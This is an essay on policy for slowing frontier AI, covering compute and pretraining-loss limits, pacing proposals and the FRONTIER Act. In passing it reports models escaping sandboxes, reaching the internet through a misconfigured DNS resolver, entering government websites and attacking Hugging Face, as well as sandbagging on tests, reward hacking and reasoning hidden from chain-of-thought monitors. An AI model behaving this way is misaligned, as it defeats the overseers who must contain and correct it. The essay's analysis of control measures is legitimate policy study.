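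The model also overstates how many people die in the near future. Its annual death rate of 2.5% assumes that deaths are spread evenly over a 40-year life expectancy, but 170,000 deaths a day come to about 0.8% of the world's population each year. That share would rise as the people alive today grow older. With a death rate of 1%, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is more than eight years instead of eight months.

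Bostrom acknowledges that the model includes only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and in a 2003 paper he showed that very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who values those generations, if the delays make extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom's new paper and calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

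Bostrom prefers a late pause to an early one. He expects safety research to be most productive once researchers can study the finished system, so he would move quickly until superintelligence was ready and then hold it back for some months or a few years. This argues against stopping now, but not against giving governments the legal power to stop later. It also assumes that people can control the system while they study it, which Christiano doubts.

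*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a forum post, makes the economic version of the argument by comparing a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880. If AI can replace human labour, simple growth models predict that economies would grow at least ten times as fast, so stopping AI would prevent nearly all future growth. A permanent ban would therefore be extremely expensive, but a two-year slowdown would mostly postpone the gains by two years or less, and people could keep finding uses for existing models in the meantime. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to transform most industries, a short delay should cost less.

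### Licences, large companies and the state

A slowdown needs somebody with the power to enforce it, and that power could outlast the emergency. Bostrom warns that a strong apparatus of control could make the world more totalitarian. He also worries that a national security exemption would move AI work into the military, where outsiders would see less of it. Governments already restrict access to AI. In *What Really Needs a Pause*, the blogger akmaier objects that American restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models shut people out by nationality.

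Regulation can entrench large companies through its cost alone. A $5 million safety audit is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue, but it could bankrupt a startup that has raised $10 million. Legislators can avoid much of this by applying the law only above a high compute threshold, as California did in SB 53, because most startups cannot afford such large training runs. The threshold protects fewer small companies as chips get cheaper, and lowering it to keep up with better training methods would bring more small companies under the law.

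Some people therefore suspect that companies such as Anthropic call for limits to hold back their competitors. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) doubts the danger more than the motive, observing that three years after the 2023 pause letter "humans are still around". Motives are hard to prove either way, but it is easier to judge who would lose from a particular rule. A licence that every developer needs would mostly hurt newcomers, while a cap on the most powerful training runs would hurt the leaders first, since everyone below the cap could carry on.

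The suspicion that a slowdown at the frontier would protect the leader is therefore hard to combine with the argument that it would let followers catch up. A critic can consistently make both objections only if they concern different rules or different rivals, for instance if a law shut out American startups but did not restrict Chinese companies.

Opponents of a slowdown can be self-interested too. Rendall and colleagues note that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who opposes one, has called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Meta would profit from both. An unregulated race can also concentrate power, because the winner might end up with capabilities that nobody else could match. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator at home. A fair comparison weighs the power that a licensing office would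 gain against the power that the winner of an unregulated race would gain. Legislators can limit the office's power with court review, published decisions and an expiry date, but they would find it much harder to limit the winner's.

### Oversight without a slowdown

Anna August, who audits AI systems for a living, accepts the rivalry argument and draws a different conclusion from it. No company or country can afford to stop first, she writes, "so the pause most likely will not come". In August (2026), *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, an essay for the magazine Noema, she proposes three rules that would not slow anyone down:

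- developers would have to register frontier models before deploying them;
- they would have to report incidents within a fixed legal time limit;
- independent auditors would have access to the environments in which companies test their models, as well as to released products.

August begins with a case from her own work. A university hired her to check a chatbot meant to answer general questions about dates and administration, and she found it had been opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault, but nobody recorded it because no rule required them to. The EU's duty to report serious incidents would not have applied, since the chatbot was not a high-risk system and had done no harm. August thinks outsiders learn about such near misses only when a company chooses to tell them, and that the summer's break-ins showed the same problem on a larger scale. Staff at OpenAI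 had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside knew.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* similarly argues that the world may have lost the power to stop AI's advance but can still govern it. Both may be giving up on a stop too early. August's claim that nobody can stop first holds in the payoff table only while the risk looks low and cheating is hard to detect. Her own rules could change both conditions. Incident reports would give governments better evidence of the risk, and auditors inside test environments would make cheating easier to detect, at least in countries that let them in.

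Her rules are also easier to pass than a slowdown, because a country that adopts them gives up little to its rivals. They would suit both people who expect gradual progress and people who fear a takeover. But an auditor who found a dangerous model under these rules could only report it, and stopping the model would take another law.

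## What a slowdown would limit and how the limit would be measured

Incident reports and audits help a government judge how dangerous a model is, but a slowdown also needs a binding limit on companies. The limit has to apply to something measurable, and capability has no unit. Current laws and proposals use five different substitutes for capability. A company could obey a limit on any one of them while its models kept improving.

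| What the limit applies to | When the value is known | Who can measure it | What it misses | How a company could comply and still advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | The developer, or inspectors with chip and power records | Better methods, and gains from running a model longer | Train more efficiently |
| Pretraining loss | During training | The developer, or auditors with a private test text | What a model learns after pretraining | Do more reinforcement learning |
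| Tested capabilities | After training | The developer, outside evaluators or government institutes | Abilities that no test covers or that a model hides | Improve at untested tasks, or test late |
| Algorithmic research | While the work goes on | Auditors inside the company | Ideas that staff keep in their heads | Buy more chips, or relabel research as product work |
| AI's part in AI research | While the work goes on | The developer or resident evaluators | How much faster the research gets | Have people approve whatever the AI decides |

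Compute is the only measure available to a regulator before a model exists. If the limit is on tested capabilities, the developer has already built the model by the time anyone learns that it exceeds the limit.

### Training compute

A developer can calculate a training run's compute from the number of chips, their effective speed and the length of the run. An inspector can check the figure against electricity use without seeing the model. Legislators like the measure for this reason. California's SB 53, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

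Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such laws rest on the assumption that companies make models more capable mainly by enlarging pretraining. That assumption now looks weaker. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese AI news site 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). In March 2025 Anthropic had told the programmer Simon Willison that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also below that level, but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025).

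A threshold meant to cover frontier models may therefore miss many of them. Some could still be covered, because SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, while McCandlish was describing single training runs. Legislators could also lower the threshold, but would have to keep lowering it as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) proposes a way to measure improvements that a count of training compute misses. It defines a technique's compute-equivalent gain as the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. If a technique has a gain of 5, a model that uses it and took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train performs like one that took 10²⁶ without it. But many techniques help with only one kind of task,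 so a regulator can't adjust a model's compute count with a single multiplier.

Counting every stage of training doesn't fully solve the problem either. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that some kinds of training add more capability than others for each extra operation, and that reasoning training probably adds more. Two models trained with the same total compute could therefore differ greatly in ability.

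### Pachocki's limit on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wants a measure that reflects better methods as well as larger training runs. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI's abilities come mostly from training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large collection of text. If so, pretraining loss should track progress whether it comes from more chips, cleverer researchers or AI doing the research.

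He published OpenAI's scores to start the process, although they show competitors where the company stands. The perplexities below follow from the losses.

| Pretraining loss | Perplexity | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 held fluent conversations |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4's level |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Models began to solve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" |

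The number of likely continuations fell only from 2.7 to 2.1 between a chatbot and a model that could produce new mathematics. Nobody could have predicted from the scores alone which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki says he doesn't know what will come next.

He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and promise not to cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Once developers had reached the first milestone, they would set a new limit with a new milestone.

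It makes sense to pair this measure with this condition. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models' ability to reason without writing the steps down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. So as loss falls, models can do more reasoning without writing it down where the monitors can read it. Pachocki also expects models to get better at noticing when they are being tested.

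Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki names neither the first limit nor a starting date. The starting date matters a lot at the current pace. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about four and a half months on the slope that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted to OpenAI's 2026 scores, compared with nearly three years on the slope for the years before. If companies spent a year negotiating a limit of 0.70, it might be out of date before they signed it.

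### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He also cautioned that the two companies' scores are not comparable. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

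Part of the difference in units comes from how models split text. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average penalty per piece. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total penalty of 800. If one splits the passage into 1,000 pieces and the other into 1,300, their losses are:

800 / 1,000 = 0.80 and 800 / 1,300 = 0.62

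The second model would appear to be past the 0.68 to 0.70 range even though it is no better. Dividing the total penalty by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, if both companies used the same test text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, by Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, says that a reasonable third party could make a shared test fairly easily.

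Kaplan's most important objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists the figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
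| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6, so 12 points is most of a year's progress at that rate. The gap is smaller among three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

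The industry's recent history also supports Kaplan. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models. OpenAI's loss barely changed in that period. If the companies had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss, that limit would have restrained very little of the progress that followed.

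A limit on loss could make AI more dangerous. Companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against people's intentions. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at exercises, so a badly built exercise can reward cheating. Anthropic has thousands of these exercises and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). The concern is serious, but companies already do a great deal of reinforcement learning, and nobody knows how much more they would do under a limit.

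Kaplan also thinks companies could manipulate the score with almost no effort. A limit on loss would give them a reason to make their models score badly, which is much easier than scoring well, as they try to do on ordinary benchmarks. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives Z a probability of zero.

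An auditor would notice that trick, but smaller ones could be enough. Suppose a model gives a probability of about one in 500 million to a piece of text that makes up one-thousandth of the test. The penalty each time is about 20, so the average loss rises by roughly 0.02, nearly as much as OpenAI's loss fell in a typical year before 2026. Auditors could look for this by reading the training code and data, and by briefly retraining the model to bring out any ability the company had hidden. Their job would be harder if a company started training its models to do something other than predict the next piece of text, because the company might have a good technical reason for the change.

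These objections are strong against a limit on loss alone, but that is not quite what Pachocki proposed. Larsen and colleagues share most of Kaplan's worries but still support the limit, because they think it would slow progress and create a first standard that the industry could amend. However, they consider it plausible that a company could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. If so, a limit on pretraining would come too late to prevent the development that most worries Christiano.

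### Tested capabilities

Kaplan wants companies to track three things besides loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A few days before Kaplan's post, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic said it preferred capability tests but didn't name a concrete measure.

Anthropic calculates overall capability with a method from educational testing called item response theory, which *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* outlines. In a standard form, the expected score on a benchmark is:

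score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because all benchmarks share one scale, evaluators can estimate C from whichever tests a model has taken and replace old tests without starting again.

The formula also shows why tests stop working as scores approach 100%. Raising a score from 97% to 99% takes about the same gain in capability as raising it from 50% to 75%. On a 200-question test, the first gain adds four correct answers and the second adds 50. A few badly written questions could therefore hide a large improvement, and a company close to the limit could dispute every such question.

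Test scores also depend on whether the model shows its full ability. If models increasingly recognize tests, as Pachocki expects, a low score may mean only that the model deliberately underperformed. A company could also stay under the limit by making little effort to draw out its model's best performance. Independent evaluators can reduce that problem if they have enough time and access.

Loss and capability tests may work better together than either does alone. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A regulator could treat a falling loss as the signal to begin testing, then use the test results to decide whether to stop training. The company would then get a warning during training, when stopping would still lose it little money.

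### Limits on research

Christiano demands that companies stop working on better algorithms until they can protect them from theft. This would act at an earlier stage and also address a weakness of Pachocki's proposal, which would let an overhang of unused methods build up. Larsen and colleagues would support Pachocki's limit much more strongly if it also restricted this overhang.

To check that algorithmic work had stopped, auditors could train two small models on the same data with the same compute, one with the company's latest methods and the other with its methods from the day of the halt. If the first model had a lower loss, research had continued. But a small trial might miss methods that need very large runs to show their full benefit. It would also miss an idea that a researcher had written down but not yet tried.

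Auditors would also have to decide which work the limit covers. A technique that makes a model cheaper to run for customers also makes it cheaper to run as an automated researcher, and research into how a model works can reveal how to improve it. A simpler rule would limit the share of a company's chips used for capabilities research. Officials could check that share from computing records, though Larsen and colleagues warn that a company could quickly move chips back to that research.

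Other proposals focus on who does the research. In September 2026 AI Safety Connect, which brings officials and AI researchers together around international summits, published a civil-society statement on limiting recursive self-improvement. Kaplan similarly writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Such a limit would come closest to targeting the process that Christiano fears. Lorica expects AI's share of development work to deserve at least as much attention in 2027 as the usual performance measures.

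A legal cap on the share of AI research and development led by AI would be easy to evade, because a company could lower the share by hiring people to do more work of little value. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August. If Claude led 26 units of work out of 100 and staff added another 30, Claude's share would fall to 20% even though it was doing as much as before.

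A rule that people must approve what the AI does avoids this, but it can't practically cover every decision. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. If a person spent ten seconds on each, the company would need about 17,000 full-time staff to approve them, and the staff would soon approve decisions without thinking. A workable rule would have to name a small number of decisions that people must make themselves, such as starting a large training run, changing what a model is rewarded for or giving agents access to new systems.

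### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* focuses more on who should agree to a slowdown than on what to measure. Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers now have something useful to study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

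His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic commits itself to this step now, whatever others do, and wants governments to require it of its competitors.
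2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". This depends on the other companies and partly on governments, because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. Anthropic can't do this itself.

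The one step that binds Anthropic, a commitment to host evaluators inside the company, doesn't slow its work. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside some banks. They could report that a model was improving dangerously fast, but the commitment gives them no power to stop the work. They would still help with a later slowdown, because companies are more likely to keep to a limit if they can see that their competitors are doing so.

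Amodei's forecast leaves little time for the other two steps. He worries that within six to 12 months of his September essay (between March and September 2027), a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, so he is asking for less than Christiano. He sets no numerical limit on how fast progress may go.

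### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has twice stopped some of its own work. In August, it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Axios reported that the pause covered some reinforcement learning and was to last two weeks.

On 20 September, a research model still in training gained limited access to the internet through a misconfigured DNS resolver, part of the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI's monitoring detected this, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026). OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission.

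OpenAI said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It restarted training after investigating the escape and strengthening its defences. By late October it had announced that it would no longer give frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). A central system called Control Room can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and output also stops if Control Room fails. OpenAI continually has its strongest models try to break out, and admits that it can't guarantee they will always fail.

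Eleven days is about 3% of a year, enough for OpenAI's loss to fall by about 0.005 at the 2026 slope. The real delay was probably shorter, because researchers could keep working on new methods while the large runs were paused. During the pause OpenAI also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks and needed better protection against unauthorised behaviour. By 22 November the company had released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

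OpenAI may have given up unusually little by pausing. Earlier in September it was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company with that shortage can use the chips freed by a pause in training to serve paying customers. During a year-long pause, it would also have to worry about competitors' newer models. Altman had told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other companies, but OpenAI paused alone in September.

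These pauses show that a leading company can stop its largest runs at short notice and restart them without obvious harm to its business. They are much weaker evidence that a company would keep to a limit it disliked, because OpenAI decided when to stop, what it had to repair and whether the repairs were good enough. Both pauses were responses to incidents, so a limit on pretraining loss would not have required either.

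While the September pause was still in force, OpenAI proposed a different kind of condition for continuing. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training that Pachocki's measure leaves out. Ideally each document would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. A safety case can also cover dangers that no single score would show, but for now the company that wants to continue is also the one that judges whether the argument is convincing.

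## National laws that could force companies to slow down

OpenAI decided for itself when its September pause could end, because no AI law gave that decision to anyone else. Several proposals would do so. A law can ban a kind of AI, require a licence before training, let officials halt a particular model, require companies to admit auditors, or make them pay for harm after it occurs. How much a law slows a company depends on what it forbids, who decides, the penalty for breaking it, and how soon it takes effect.

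The main AI safety bill in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further and ban superintelligence. Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft of its own. The table compares all three with existing rules.

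| Law or proposal | What it forbids or requires | Who decides | Penalty | Soonest it could bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's ban | No superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until a regulator is working | A new federal department | "Corporate death penalty"; up to 20 years in prison | On enactment, for the pause |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Stop developing, using or releasing a named model | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to court review | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison | On enactment |
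| FRONTIER Act, audits | Publish a safety framework, follow it and let outsiders check | Auditors and the Commerce Department | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Within a year of enactment |
| Anthropic's draft | Stop releasing or using a model | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Contempt of court | After a court case |
| EU AI Act | Restrict or withdraw a model on the European market | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover | In force |
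| California's SB 53 | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | The state attorney general, through the courts | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| White House Accord | Set up safety teams and hire auditors | The companies | None | Not binding; first date is 31 December 2026 |

### The FRONTIER Act

The bill would impose more duties on larger companies. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and over $10 billion in AI spending would also have to admit an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department,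 who could see unredacted records at any time.

Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the ordinary auditor checks only whether a company follows its own framework, while the licensed evaluator judges whether the precautions are adequate. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator who expected AI to cure most diseases could therefore approve a model with a substantial chance of causing disaster. Similarly, under Bostrom's simplest model, a very high risk of extinction is acceptable in return for longer lives.

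The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules are stricter than those in California's SB 53, which counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, so under the bill OpenAI might have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and the company could have argued about what the term means.

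Only the emergency orders could stop a training run. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, internal use or release in three steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
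2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and reach a decision, and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary can issue a final order, with written reasons, for 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.

One provisional and one final order could therefore stop a model for up to 135 days. A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but courts could suspend a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not evade it by renaming a copy.

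The legal test is easier to meet than the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" suggests. The bill defines it as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. On a literal reading, the Secretary only has to show that the risk exists now, even if the disaster might be a year away. A company's lawyers would argue for a narrower reading.

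A fine of $10 million a day is slightly more than the average daily AI spending of a developer that has only just reached the top tier, about $9 million. A much larger company could pay the fine as a cost of doing business instead of obeying an order. Companies would find it harder to accept the possible ten-year prison sentence for anyone who wilfully breaks an order.

The bill's most serious flaw is its compute threshold, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 may fall below it. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, even though the bill tells officials to account for better algorithms when they set it. As algorithms improve, the emergency power will apply to fewer of the models that might justify using it.

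The decision would also rest with one official, the Secretary, whom the president can dismiss. A licensed evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), but the Secretary could then decide to do nothing.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October. The bill covers harms similar to those in the FRONTIER Act. They must involve more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and result from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

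Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and a court reviews the decision later, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before it could block anything. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode complains that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

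Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Hashim acknowledges that the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

It is reasonable to want a judge involved, because a government that can halt any model can punish a company it dislikes. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft with its own treatment by the Trump administration in mind. But the FRONTIER Act already provides some protection by requiring written reasons, putting an expiry date on every order and barring every federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on these grounds by any other route. It does this without making the government win a case first, which could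 take weeks in an emergency that might last hours.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company's draft bill "doesn't include everything we would ultimately like to see passed into law". In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that a draft bill is what a company asks for, so a weak one lowers the starting point for negotiation. Cimino has promised to revise the wording that would override state laws.

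### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders announced his bill on 3 September, becoming the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The full proposal followed on 23 September and would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, as Barrett reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

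How much of the industry the ban would reach depends on its definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's outline, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part goes well beyond the usual meaning of superintelligence, because AI that merely matched people would count. On the day Sanders announced the ban, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might already qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the ban could cover a product that people were already using, and the new department would have to supervise its destruction.

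The department would also monitor models throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as unauthorised hacking or ignoring shutdown commands. These powers would have applied to the models behind the 2026 break-ins, which the ban would not have covered.

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the regulator was running and had clear rules for reviewing models. Any delay in setting up the regulator would therefore prolong the pause, whereas such delays normally leave an industry unregulated. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, opened a year after its law passed, with most of its rules still unwritten. A pause on the same timetable would last well over a year. It could also end too soon, since an administration that opposed it could declare an unfinished regulator ready. Sanders's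 data centre bill from March, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), would similarly ban construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI.

A company that broke the ban would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves the company. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which they compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. These penalties would probably deter a company with known offices and data centres. They would be less likely to deter a developer abroad, so the bill also commits the United States to seeking an international ban.

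### Licences and Amodei's speed limit

A licence puts the burden of proof on the company, which can't begin development until it has shown that its precautions are good enough. American law already treats nuclear reactors and new medicines this way. Under an emergency order, development continues until the government shows that a model is dangerous. A regulator that is slow or short of staff would therefore delay a company that needs a licence, but would leave it free to continue if the regulator could only issue emergency orders.

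The FRONTIER Act licenses evaluators but does not require a licence for training runs. The proposal closest to a training licence comes from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposes five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model and could block its training as well as its release. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and a qualified agency would hold back models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities.

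Parekh thinks the testing and capability rules together nearly amount to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a training run even if no disaster was imminent. This is stricter than the FRONTIER Act's emergency power and far stricter than the draft Anthropic was circulating six weeks earlier.

The speed limit is the most original of the five. After a company trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve later ones, and the agency could make the wait much longer. Suppose each model builds its successor, in the loop that Christiano fears. The number of generations in a year could then be at most:

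generations per year = 365 / (waiting period in days + days to build the next model)

| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

A fixed wait would slow development only modestly while models take months to build, but far more if the loop of AI improving AI speeds up. If a new model appeared every week, a 90-day wait would prevent more than nine-tenths of the new generations. The rule therefore suits the danger it is meant for, and companies would lose less from it today than from a cap on compute. However, it limits only the newest model, so people could keep improving the technology during the wait with the help of the previous one. A company could also try to advance in steps too small to count as "significantly greater". Anthropic's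 own version of the rule lets the new model do safety work, so a company might describe capability research as safety work.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and that it gave staff time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. Anthropic is also moving over 100 more technical staff to safety and security work, Parekh reports, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

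In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI past human control, in which case the waits would add 6 × 14 = 84 days, less than three months. He thinks a company in that position should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Amodei wants the longer wait only if a law imposes it on everyone. If each model takes four months to build, a 14-day wait reduces the number of generations by about a tenth (see table), so at that pace it is more useful for testing the rule than for slowing development.

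Nobody has yet turned the waiting period into a bill. Cimino said in October that Anthropic was still working out whether the ideas in Amodei's first essay could become policy language. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that if nobody designs workable mechanisms now, politicians will rush to adopt a flawed one.

### What governments can do today

The newest American commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the companies signed on 29 September. On 3 December Reuters reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls that the auditors are supposed to apply are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. Nobody can fine a company that misses either date. An executive order Trump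 signed earlier in the year set up federal reviews of new frontier models, but Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call notes that these are voluntary too. Amodei asked in June for mandatory testing instead, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

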